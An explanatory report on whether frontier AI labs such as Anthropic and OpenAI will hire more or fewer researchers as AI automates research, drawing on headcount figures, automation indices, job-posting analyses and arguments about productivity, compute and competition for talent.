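# Whether frontier AI labs will hire more or fewer researchers as superhuman AI nears

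## What the question asks, and how to measure an answer

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ researchers, who devise and test ways of making models more capable or safer, and engineers, who write the code and keep the computing systems running. Their staffs have multiplied since 2022. In that time they have also built AI systems that write code and run experiments, and they now use those systems for much of their own research. Research automation is the use of AI to do AI research and engineering that people did before. Several labs aim to automate this work fully, which could lead to superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research.

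People disagree about whether the labs will keep hiring human researchers as superhuman AI nears. Some think AI makes each researcher more productive and so more worth hiring. Others think AI will take over the work and hiring will fall. There are also worries that secrecy, mergers or state control will close the labs to newcomers, whatever AI can do.

The answer matters most to people who want to make AI safer from inside a lab. Someone choosing between applying now and applying as a stronger candidate after a four-year doctorate has to guess whether labs will still be hiring by then. The hiring window is the period in which an outsider can still join a lab early enough to affect how it builds superhuman AI, and nobody knows how long it will last.

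Staffing also affects who controls the technology. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), which proposes ways of tracking research automation, warns that if a lab needs fewer researchers, control could end up in fewer hands. Fewer people would check what the AI systems produce, and those who remained might lose the detailed, hands-on knowledge of the code that they need to notice errors. In the extreme case, a handful of people would decide whether to develop a dangerous capability, with few checks on them inside or outside the company. The paper also gives two reasons to expect the opposite. AI could take over routine work and leave researchers more time for oversight, and AI agents leave far more complete records of what they did than people do. It adds that researchers could just as well spend the freed time making models more capable.

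### Four quantities

"More or fewer researchers" can refer to any of four quantities. Headcount is the number of people a lab employs on a given date. Gross hiring is the number it hires in a period, including replacements for those who left. Net hiring is gross hiring minus departures, which is the change in headcount. The fourth is the share of staff who are researchers. These quantities can move in different directions at once.

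Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, and loses 10% of its staff a year. In the first year, 40 researchers and 60 other employees leave, and the lab replaces them all. Headcount stays at 1,000, so net hiring is zero, even though the lab hired 100 people. The same numbers leave in the second year, but the lab now relies on AI for its research and wants more salespeople, so it hires 20 researchers and 180 other employees.

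| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff at year's end | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Researchers at year's end | 400 | 380 |
| Gross hiring of researchers | 40 | 20 |
| Net hiring of researchers | 0 | −20 |
| Researchers as a share of staff | 40% | 35% |

The lab's total staff grew by a tenth in the year it halved its research hiring, so a reader who saw only the total would call it an expanding company. The lab hired 20 researchers that year even as its research staff shrank, which shows that a lab said to be "cutting" researchers may still be hiring them. The size of the research staff depends on departures as much as on hiring. If only 10 researchers had left in the second year, the same 20 hires would have raised the research staff to 410, with half as many openings as the year before.

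So an applicant should care about gross hiring, and someone who worries about concentrated control should care about research headcount. But gross hiring overstates a newcomer's chances because it includes people who move from one lab to another, filling a vacancy without adding anyone to the industry.

Real figures diverge in the same way. Over a year, the technical share of Anthropic's workforce fell from 61% to 56% while technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. "Technical" there covers engineers as well as researchers. Two labs could also use the same label for different groups of people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts any member of the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and leave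 out anyone who builds products on top of existing models.

### The stages between now and superhuman AI

The answer may also change as superhuman AI gets closer. Separating four stages is useful, though they may overlap and labs may reach them at different times.

In the earliest period, people run the research and hand pieces of it to AI systems. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable in this period because AI lets each researcher do more. They say headcount could stay high or even rise as long as some necessary activity still depends on people.

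The automated coder, which comes next, is an AI system that could take over all the coding work of a frontier lab. It would do the main part of an engineer's job if that job was mostly writing code, while a researcher with a list of untested ideas could use it to test them sooner if the lab had computing power to spare. Engineering and research hiring could therefore move in different directions at this stage.

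After that come systems that run whole research projects, from choosing experiments to interpreting results, while people choose among projects. In Transformer's 2025 explainer *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, suggested that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations, and that a lab with AI of equal skill could run thousands or millions of copies. Hiring at this stage would depend on how much judgement was left to people and how many people it required. Superhuman AI would be better than people at that judgement too. A lab that still hired researchers would need some reason other than their ability, such as a law requiring human sign-off or its own wish to keep people in charge.

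The line between the automated coder and the project-running system may be thinner than it looks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in his newsletter in 2026 that AI could already automate vast stretches of AI engineering and perhaps all of it, while it was unclear how much of AI research it could do. The evidence that Clark, in *Import AI 455*, collected points that way. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make the training code for a small language model run faster. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. On a test closer to research, in which AI systems had to fine-tune small models to do better on a set of benchmarks, the best systems scored 25% to 28% that spring, against 51% for versions that human experts had tuned. (Newer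 models have come out since.)

Clark then doubted that the distinction matters much. He says most progress in AI comes from scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, very little of which requires radical new ideas. If he is right, a lab could go from automated coding to automated research without waiting for AI that can produce such ideas, and the stage in which researchers thrive while coders struggle would be short.

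Strong hiring at one stage is also weak evidence about hiring at the next. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do most research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the direction, still limited progress. Automating that last activity could speed up progress enormously but barely change the measurements. A lab might therefore keep hiring until quite late and then stop needing to.

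### Where research automation stood in autumn 2026

By the labs' own accounts, their AI in the autumn of 2026 went well beyond simple assistance but could not yet run whole projects on its own.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI bases the intern claim on what it calls "our measurements", many of which appear in the announcement. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' running time for every eight-hour day of human labour. Until June the agents'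 total had been lower than the humans'.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents. It doesn't show that agents have replaced three researchers, because an hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

Other figures in OpenAI's post are more useful for judging staffing. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This is in slight tension with talk of tasks lasting days, although the phrase "under human direction" allows for such interventions. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Agents had visibly displaced help from colleagues, though.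 Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype that it published in September, sorts the company's research and development by how much of the work its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and none was at AL5.

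A share of the work is also a poor guide to how many people the work requires, because the amount of work is not fixed. Suppose Anthropic had doubled its research output between February and August. The 74% of August's work that Claude did not lead would then be about one and a half times the company's total output in February. The index can therefore rise whether a lab wants more people or fewer.

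Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports later figures from Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. The value of the company's own use of Claude, at customer prices, overtook its monthly staff costs in April 2026. Those costs exclude stock-based pay, so they understate what the staff cost. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the company's engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing AI-generated work. Headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so automation and employment had risen together up to then.

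All of this is self-reported by companies with a stake in the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing documents as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves itself, the core of the business plan. A company that sells investors on automation has a motive to make it look advanced. Chan and colleagues note that a lab might instead understate how much it had automated if it feared government intervention. The methods are also new. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes difficulties including the lack of a standard methodology and the risk of using AI systems to grade AI-generated work.

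METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey was little evidence of the overall level of risk because of its sample size and framing, among other faults. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. These criticisms don't show that the September index is wrong, but they are a reason to trust the direction of such numbers more than their exact values.

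### What a lab could publish about its staff

Better measurements are possible, and most of the data for them already exists. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of research automation, four of which are relevant to staffing.

The most direct measure is the headcount of AI researchers, broken down by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance, estimated from things like salaries or computing budgets. Personnel departments already hold most of this data, and outsiders can piece some of it together from public sources such as LinkedIn. A fall in headcount would suggest more automation, but it might equally reflect a funding cycle, the labour market or a change of strategy. A widening gap between the strongest and weakest performers could be a sign that AI tools raise the performance of those who use them well. The proposal has one gap that matters to applicants, because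 regular headcounts show net hiring, but gross hiring can't be calculated unless the lab also reports departures.

Another metric is how researchers spend their time, measured by software that categorizes what is on their screens. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to prompting AI systems and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation, and it could appear while headcount was still rising. Staff surveys are cheaper, and one suggested question is how far AI tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher, which is close to what a hiring manager has to decide. The answers are subjective, and METR's complaints about Anthropic's survey apply here too.

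The remaining one is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

The capital share should rise if AI takes over work that people did, but it can also rise for other reasons. A hypothetical lab that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it raises its computing budget to $1.8 billion and keeps every researcher, the share rises to 90%. The metric is therefore informative about staffing only alongside a headcount. Chan and colleagues intend their metrics to be used in combination, since each has confounders that another can help rule out. They also warn that many of the metrics register automation only after it has happened. A fall in research headcount could therefore appear too late to help someone decide when to apply.

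## How fast the labs have hired up to 2026

The labs' total headcount had not fallen by the autumn of 2026. Staff numbers at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two frontier labs with the fullest public record, had multiplied since the start of 2023.

The earliest figures in that record come from The Information, a technology news outlet. In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 to 275.

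The firmest later figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, which is a reason to trust it more than an interview or a leak. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing shows that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

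OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Its recent numbers therefore come from the press. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026).

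Revelio Labs, an outside workforce-data firm, also has quarterly estimates for Anthropic, which Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) reproduces.

| Lab | Date | Headcount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press report |
| Anthropic | End of 2023 | 701 | Outside estimate |
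| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Company statement |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | 1,314 | Outside estimate |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 3,013 | Outside estimate |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | 3,830 | Outside estimate |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Company statement |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Press report, unnamed sources |
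| OpenAI | End of 2026 | about 8,000 | Press report of a plan |
| Cohere | January 2023 | 150 | Press report |
| Cohere | Late 2023 | 275 | Press report |

The outside estimates are too high. Revelio's number for the end of 2023 is more than double the press figure, and its number for the end of 2024 is 40% above the company's own. Combining outside estimates with company figures therefore gives wrong growth rates. Anthropic grew 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026 on its own figures, but only fourfold if Revelio's number is used for 2024. Sci-Tech Today also misreads the series. It puts growth at 13.4% a year and concludes that hiring is slowing, yet in its own table Anthropic's staff rose from 1,573 to 3,830 in the year to early 2026, an increase of more than 140%.

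Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta's AI labs and xAI are harder to count because each lab is part of a much larger company. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose headcount includes its rocket workers. SpaceX had about 22,000 employees when it went public in June, according to *Mỹ*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on CNN.

Anthropic's percentage growth has slowed, but the number of people it adds each year has kept rising. Its staff grew 3.5-fold in 2023 (a net gain of 215 people), about 3-fold in 2024 (about 640) and about 2.7-fold a year since then (roughly 2,500 a year). A falling growth rate therefore doesn't show that jobs are getting scarcer. OpenAI grew more slowly in percentage terms, about 2.2-fold a year between late 2023 and March 2026.

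Staff numbers have grown much more slowly than revenue, though. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. The company credits part of the gap between staff and revenue growth to its staff's use of Claude. Its revenue per employee reached $6.6 million over the year to September, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* gives $2.5 million for Google. At Google's ratio, Anthropic would have needed about 14,000 people to earn the same revenue.

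Automation is only one possible reason for that gap. A company that sells access to a model can also serve ten times as many customers by renting more computers, with few extra staff. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on personnel. Neither figure separates out research, so they don't give the capital share described in the previous section. But they help explain how a company could grow its staff more than fivefold and still need far less labour per dollar of revenue.

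### The competition for researchers

In the summer of 2025 Meta began recruiting its rivals' staff for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. According to Mint, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, refused to match the largest offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. By August Meta had hired at least two people from Anthropic, both of whom had previously spent years at Meta.

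Amodei's objection also helps explain how poaching raises pay across a company. A lab that matches Meta's offer to one engineer has to explain to her colleagues why they earn a fraction as much. If it then raises their pay too, the lab spends more on salaries but has no more engineers than before.

The same thing can happen across the industry. Suppose that only 1,000 people can do a certain kind of research and three labs employ all of them. One lab doubles its pay and takes 50 people from a competitor, which replaces them with 50 from the third lab. The labs have now made 100 hires and all three are paying more, but there are still only 1,000 researchers. The total rises only if the third lab recruits from outside the thousand, for example among new PhDs. But it might decide that newcomers can't replace the people it lost and leave the jobs open.

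High pay should eventually increase the supply of researchers by drawing in people from physics, finance or ordinary software work. Headcounts suggest that the labs did hire many outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 460 employees in early 2023 and more than 9,000 by 2026, and moves between the two can't have added to that total. Some of the new employees came from Google and Meta, and many work in sales, but the labs clearly did much more than hire the same few researchers from each other.

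In August 2025, Anthropic hired the three founders of Humanloop and most of its engineers and researchers without buying the company, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. Humanloop was a London startup that helped businesses test language models. The move increased Anthropic's research capacity without adding to the number of people in the AI industry. This kind of hiring is little help to outsiders unless they already work at a promising startup.

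Staff move between labs in several directions. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists among OpenAI's recruits a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs, which Meta had filled a year earlier by recruiting from other labs. Departing staff can also start new labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for staff and employs thousands of people who might otherwise never have worked at a frontier lab.

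SignalFire, a venture capital firm, compared companies' hiring in 2025 by dividing the number of engineers each one hired by the number it lost. Mint gives the ratios as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. For every 100 engineers hired, Anthropic had a net gain of 63, OpenAI 54, Meta 52 and Google about 15, so by this measure most of Google's hires replaced people who had left.

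A low ratio can result from slow hiring even when few people leave. Google told Mint that its attrition was very low, which is consistent with a ratio of 1.17 if it was also hiring few engineers relative to its size. SignalFire itself cautioned against expecting companies as established as Google and Meta to grow like startups.

The ratio for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the company's later filing. If it had held for all staff from the end of 2024 to September 2026, Anthropic would have hired about 7,000 people and lost about 2,600 of them to reach 5,300. But according to Tiền Phong, Andrew Benson, whose firm Hill.com tracks shareholdings in private companies, describes departures from Anthropic as very rare. Engineers may leave more often than other staff, or SignalFire may have missed many of the hires. SignalFire's figures are more useful for ranking the labs than for counting hires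 and departures.

Employees at Anthropic have had a strong reason to stay. Hill.com estimates that about 5,100 of them, or 96%, held stock worth more than $1 million at the price of the November share sale. Few departures mean few replacement hires, so nearly all of Anthropic's openings must have come from growth. That could change now that the shares trade publicly, because staff who can sell their stock are freer to retire or start companies, and Anthropic may hire people to replace them.

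Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were 486% higher than a year before, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic attributes the increase to a larger staff, but headcount was growing only about 2.7-fold a year, so the cost of an average employee must have roughly doubled. Most of the increase was stock, and a rising share price makes stock awards more expensive even if salaries don't change. TechRadar puts the cost at more than $322,000 per employee for the third quarter alone, nearly two thirds of it stock. That figure includes payroll taxes and benefits and averages across all staff, so it is a poor guide to what a new researcher earns.

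### Altman's slowdown and the plan to double

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a livestreamed town hall in January 2026 that the company would "dramatically slow down" its hiring but would "keep hiring". He didn't want to recruit aggressively, find that AI could suddenly do much of the work and then have to tell people the company needed fewer of them. Briefly's *Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to 'dramatically slow down'*, a digest of Business Insider's coverage, adds that the company expected to do more with fewer people and had no plan to replace its workforce wholesale.

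Some observers thought money was the real reason OpenAI slowed its hiring. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, points out that the company was losing billions of dollars a quarter while planning to spend more than $1 trillion on data centres. A chief executive in that position might well prefer to attribute slower hiring to how capable his product is.

The Financial Times reported the plan for 8,000 employees two months later. Futurism noted that the plan, if confirmed, would be a striking counterpoint to the idea that AI has freed companies from relying on human staff. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Altman's announcement if he meant that OpenAI would hire more slowly than before. Growing from 4,500 to 8,000 in nine months would mean a net gain of about 390 people a month, compared with an average of about 140 since late 2023. Even as a percentage,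 the planned growth was about as fast as in the previous two years.

Altman may have meant that OpenAI would hire more slowly than it would have without AI. A company whose business grows fast enough can double its staff and still employ far fewer people than it once expected to need, and Anthropic's revenue per employee is consistent with this. But this reading fits any headcount. If OpenAI had planned for 12,000 employees, someone could still claim that it would have needed 20,000 without AI.

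OpenAI may also have changed its mind. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connects the plan to a push to sell AI to businesses, when credit card data suggested that OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic. An OpenAI spokesman called it "insane" to infer market share from that data, because large clients don't pay for multimillion-dollar contracts by card. His objection is reasonable, but OpenAI was hiring as if it took the competition seriously. A company can believe that AI will reduce its need for staff in a few years and still want thousands more people this year to avoid losing customers to a rival.

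The slowdown and the expansion could also apply to different jobs. Most of the new hires were to go into product development, engineering, research and sales. But The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* adds that OpenAI was recruiting specialists in "technical ambassadorship" to help companies use its tools in their work, and that much of the hiring probably had to do with a product that requires development at the customer's own site. OpenAI could need many more people for that while hiring fewer for work that AI can do. Acquisitions may also have added staff without ordinary recruiting, since OpenAI agreed that month to buy two startups, Promptfoo and Astral, though firms like these would supply only a small part of 3,500 new employees.

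The plan may also never have gone ahead in full. It was a target, known only through unnamed sources, and OpenAI has since had trouble paying for its ambitions. NTV reported in December that the company's annualised revenue was about 20% below its internal target for the quarter and that it was on course to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, some 80% more than it had forecast in February. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, which makes it harder to justify hiring researchers for long-term work. OpenAI's staff numbers should become public when it files openly for its listing.

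The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI wanted to expand its sales force quickly, whatever it expected AI to do to its other jobs. Altman may have been sincere in January about the work he thought AI would take over. The plan to double in size is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted many more researchers, because most of its job advertisements at the time were for other work.

### What the advertised jobs were for

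In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted by category the jobs that the labs were advertising in early March 2026, the month of the reported plan. The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was "go-to-market", which covers sales and the jobs that support it. Some of that work is technical, such as helping a customer build AI into its business.

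| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Part of that spent helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Everything else, March 2026 | 57% | 65% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting sales and research. It includes product and engineering jobs as well as operations and legal work.

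A lab can hire far more people for sales than for research and still take on more researchers than it used to. If OpenAI had filled 3,500 new jobs in the proportions of its March advertisements, with 7 per cent in research, it would have hired about 245 researchers and 980 people in go-to-market roles. Those 245 researchers would equal almost two thirds of the company's entire staff in February 2023.

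Much of the remaining hiring depended on what each company had decided to build. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, 15 for a consumer device and 7 in robotics. Anthropic was not designing chips and had no chip-design openings. Such jobs could disappear if a company dropped a product, even if AI had taken over none of the work.

Research openings show that at least part of the labs' demand for researchers in 2026 came from the effort to build more capable agents, which could later do research themselves. Anthropic was recruiting for teams that build reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks where a model learns from rewards for good results. One of the teams was making highly realistic settings for training agents on long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training methods in which models learn from simulators or from playing against themselves.

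Denain and Hutcheson warn that job listings show which roles a company is trying to fill, not who already works there. Twenty openings could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet. A single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI's chip jobs made up 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total and only about 50 for research. With so few research listings, research hiring could be much higher than the count suggests if a few of them each led to several hires.

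Revelio estimates, according to Sci-Tech Today, that Anthropic hired 1,948 people between January and July 2026, including 623 in technical roles and 414 in sales. That would make sales about a fifth of actual hires, well below its share of the March job advertisements. The comparison is rough because the categories don't match exactly and Revelio's headcounts for Anthropic have been too high before.

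The labs also advertise different kinds of jobs. xAI had 27 openings for people who label and produce training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertised no dedicated jobs for this work. Most other labs pay outside firms to do it or keep the hiring less visible. A headcount for xAI would therefore include data labellers whom another lab's headcount would leave out.

Advertisements probably understate research hiring in particular, because labs can fill senior research posts without advertising them, as when Zuckerberg made a personal offer to a researcher at OpenAI. The more a lab hires senior researchers this way, the smaller the share of research jobs on its careers page. These unadvertised jobs are also the hardest for a newcomer to get.

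## The case that labs will keep hiring more researchers

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a podcast interview in the spring of 2026 that Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code. "We've hired a lot more people because of that," he said, according to Business Today (2026). His reasoning was that AI lets Anthropic get more done, and that new employees become more productive as they learn to use it (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*).

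Rao's "because" is hard to test, since Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that it would probably have needed more people whether humans or AI wrote its code. Rao was also talking about the whole company, and sales was the largest category in its job advertisements at the time. Thubron doubts that the tens of thousands of people laid off by Block, Meta, Amazon and others would agree with Rao. Still, Rao's remark establishes that a lab can hand most of its coding to AI and keep expanding. The case that labs will want more researchers in particular rests on four arguments.

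### A researcher with agents is worth more

A lab has reason to hire a researcher as long as her work is worth more than she costs. Suppose she costs $1.3 million a year, roughly the annualized cost of an average Anthropic employee in the third quarter of 2026, including stock. If her work is worth $1.2 million a year, the lab should turn her down. But suppose she also uses agents that cost $150,000 a year, about what the median OpenAI researcher's agent use would cost at customer prices. If the agents double what she gets done, her work is worth $2.4 million, while she and the agents together cost $1.45 million, so the lab should hire her and anyone else like her.

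The example assumes that agents need someone to direct them. Daniel Paleka (2025) explains why that might hold for a while in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. Researchers spend much of their time on tasks that labs can readily train AI to do, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments and spotting anomalies in data. Labs can score a model's attempts at these tasks or train it to imitate recordings of their own staff. Choosing which ideas to pursue is much harder to teach, because evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after someone had it. Paleka therefore thinks that, "for the time being", labs will speed up research most by combining people and AI.

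People at Anthropic describe this kind of shift. Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind its coding agent, said that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond, *Anthropic Technical Expert*, 2026). Dario Amodei told an interviewer that some of his engineers had stopped writing code altogether (Fortune, 2026). Rao said that "everyone kind of becomes a manager."

But a lab that wants to run more agents could assign them to its current researchers. If one researcher can direct twice as many agents just as well, the lab gets the extra output for the price of the agents, without hiring a second researcher. Some labs seem to be getting more out of their existing staff. Employees told the BBC that major pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not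 easier* (2026). Meta moved existing employees onto AI projects, which staff called being "drafted", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that AI will let smaller teams do more. At Anthropic, around a third of machine learning managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

Giving existing staff more agents raises output only until they run out of attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, conclude that human attention already limits what the company's agents produce. Once everyone is directing as many agents as they can follow, a lab that wants more output has to hire. The 90-hour weeks may be a sign of the same shortage, though a lab might also prefer long hours to new hires because one person who knows a whole project doesn't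 have to explain it to anyone. Anthropic's technical hiring was still growing when those managers said they were hiring less, so some may have meant that they were hiring less than they would have without AI.

Labs can also be selective and still hire many people. In November 2024, when Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality after roughly tripling its staff in a year, Amodei said that "talent density beats talent mass." According to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, he favoured senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learned fast. Anthropic has still grown since then, but its preference for a few excellent people suggests that if labs do keep hiring more researchers, those with a record of good judgement will benefit first.

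### Cheaper research makes more projects worth doing

A lab with a hundred ideas might test only twenty because the rest don't justify weeks of a researcher's time. If agents cut the human time per project by three quarters, many of the untested ideas become worth testing. The same staff could then test eighty ideas, so the lab would need more researchers if it wanted to test more than eighty, and fewer if it didn't want to test that many.

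Demand for code has grown so much that Anthropic has hired more engineers even as each one produces far more of it. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If Anthropic had wanted only as much code as before, it could have kept one engineer in 45. The figure may overstate the gain in productivity, because agents may write more lines to do the same job, but even a tenth of that increase would have made most of the engineers redundant if the amount of work had been fixed.

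Research may be similar, at least where experiments are small. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees said coding time usually holds up small experiments, so faster coding would let researchers test many more ideas. One thought a shortage of talent limited fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose) more than a shortage of computing power did.

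Adding researchers helps less with large experiments, because computing time is limited. The interviewees imagined a company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times the labour. They guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the computing time that experiments need as the main constraint. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments. A new researcher at a lab like that would mostly add to the backlog. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods work only with large models. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

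Labs may therefore prefer to spend their money on chips, but researchers cost little by comparison. Rao calls computing power the company's "lifeblood", and Anthropic's long-term commitments, mostly for computing, come to $900.9 billion. About half of that falls due by 2030, or very roughly $100 billion a year. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $6.4 billion a year on its entire staff, so dismissing half of them would buy only about 3% more computing. A researcher whose idea made $100 billion of computing 0.01% more productive would be worth $10 million a year, several times what she costs.

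The Forethought interviewees disagreed about how many such improvements remain. Some thought AI could get much more out of each experiment by designing it better and stopping unpromising ones early. Another replied that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. The interviews can't settle this, because they covered only five people from the interviewers' own networks and took place before today's agents existed. In the scenario they discussed, AI copies also designed the better experiments. Scarce computing is a reason to hire good researchers only while people are better than AI at deciding how to use it.

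Anthropic can afford to hire both researchers and sales staff, although they compete for the same money. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* that the company has hired fewer people per dollar of revenue than earlier technology firms did, so a shortage of money is unlikely to stop it from hiring researchers.

### Rivals would hire the people a lab turned away

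A lab also has a reason to hire a researcher if she would otherwise work for a rival. Suppose her work would be worth $1 million a year to the lab and she would cost $1.3 million. Hiring her would lose the lab $300,000. But if her work at a rival would cost the lab $500,000 in lost customers, it would lose less by hiring her. Because every lab can make this calculation, together they may employ more researchers than they would if none of them had competitors.

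Labs behave as if losing researchers to each other would hurt them. Anthropic was offering base salaries above $400,000 in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Over nine weeks that year it hired Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for his work at Google DeepMind on predicting protein shapes. The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder* suggests that both could have earned more elsewhere, which would mean that labs compete on mission as well as pay. Anthropic lost only two people to Meta's recruiting drive while other labs lost dozens, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of Rao's interview. Anthropic also has a strategic reason to keep its researchers. As Mowshowitz reads its listing documents, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless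 it builds AI that improves itself.

Karpathy and Jumper are exceptional, however. Most applicants are closer to a promising graduate, and a lab that turns one away gives its rivals very little. The motive to keep researchers from rivals also depends on human talent being scarce and useful. If agents could do a researcher's work, a rival that failed to hire her would run more agents instead.

No lab can be sure when AI will make additional researchers unnecessary. Hiring for a year too long wastes some salaries, which are small next to a lab's computing bill, but a lab that stops a year too early may find that competitors have hired the people it needed. Labs will therefore probably keep hiring for longer than they need to, especially senior researchers. This argument is much weaker for newcomers, because a lab that regretted turning them away could probably find others.

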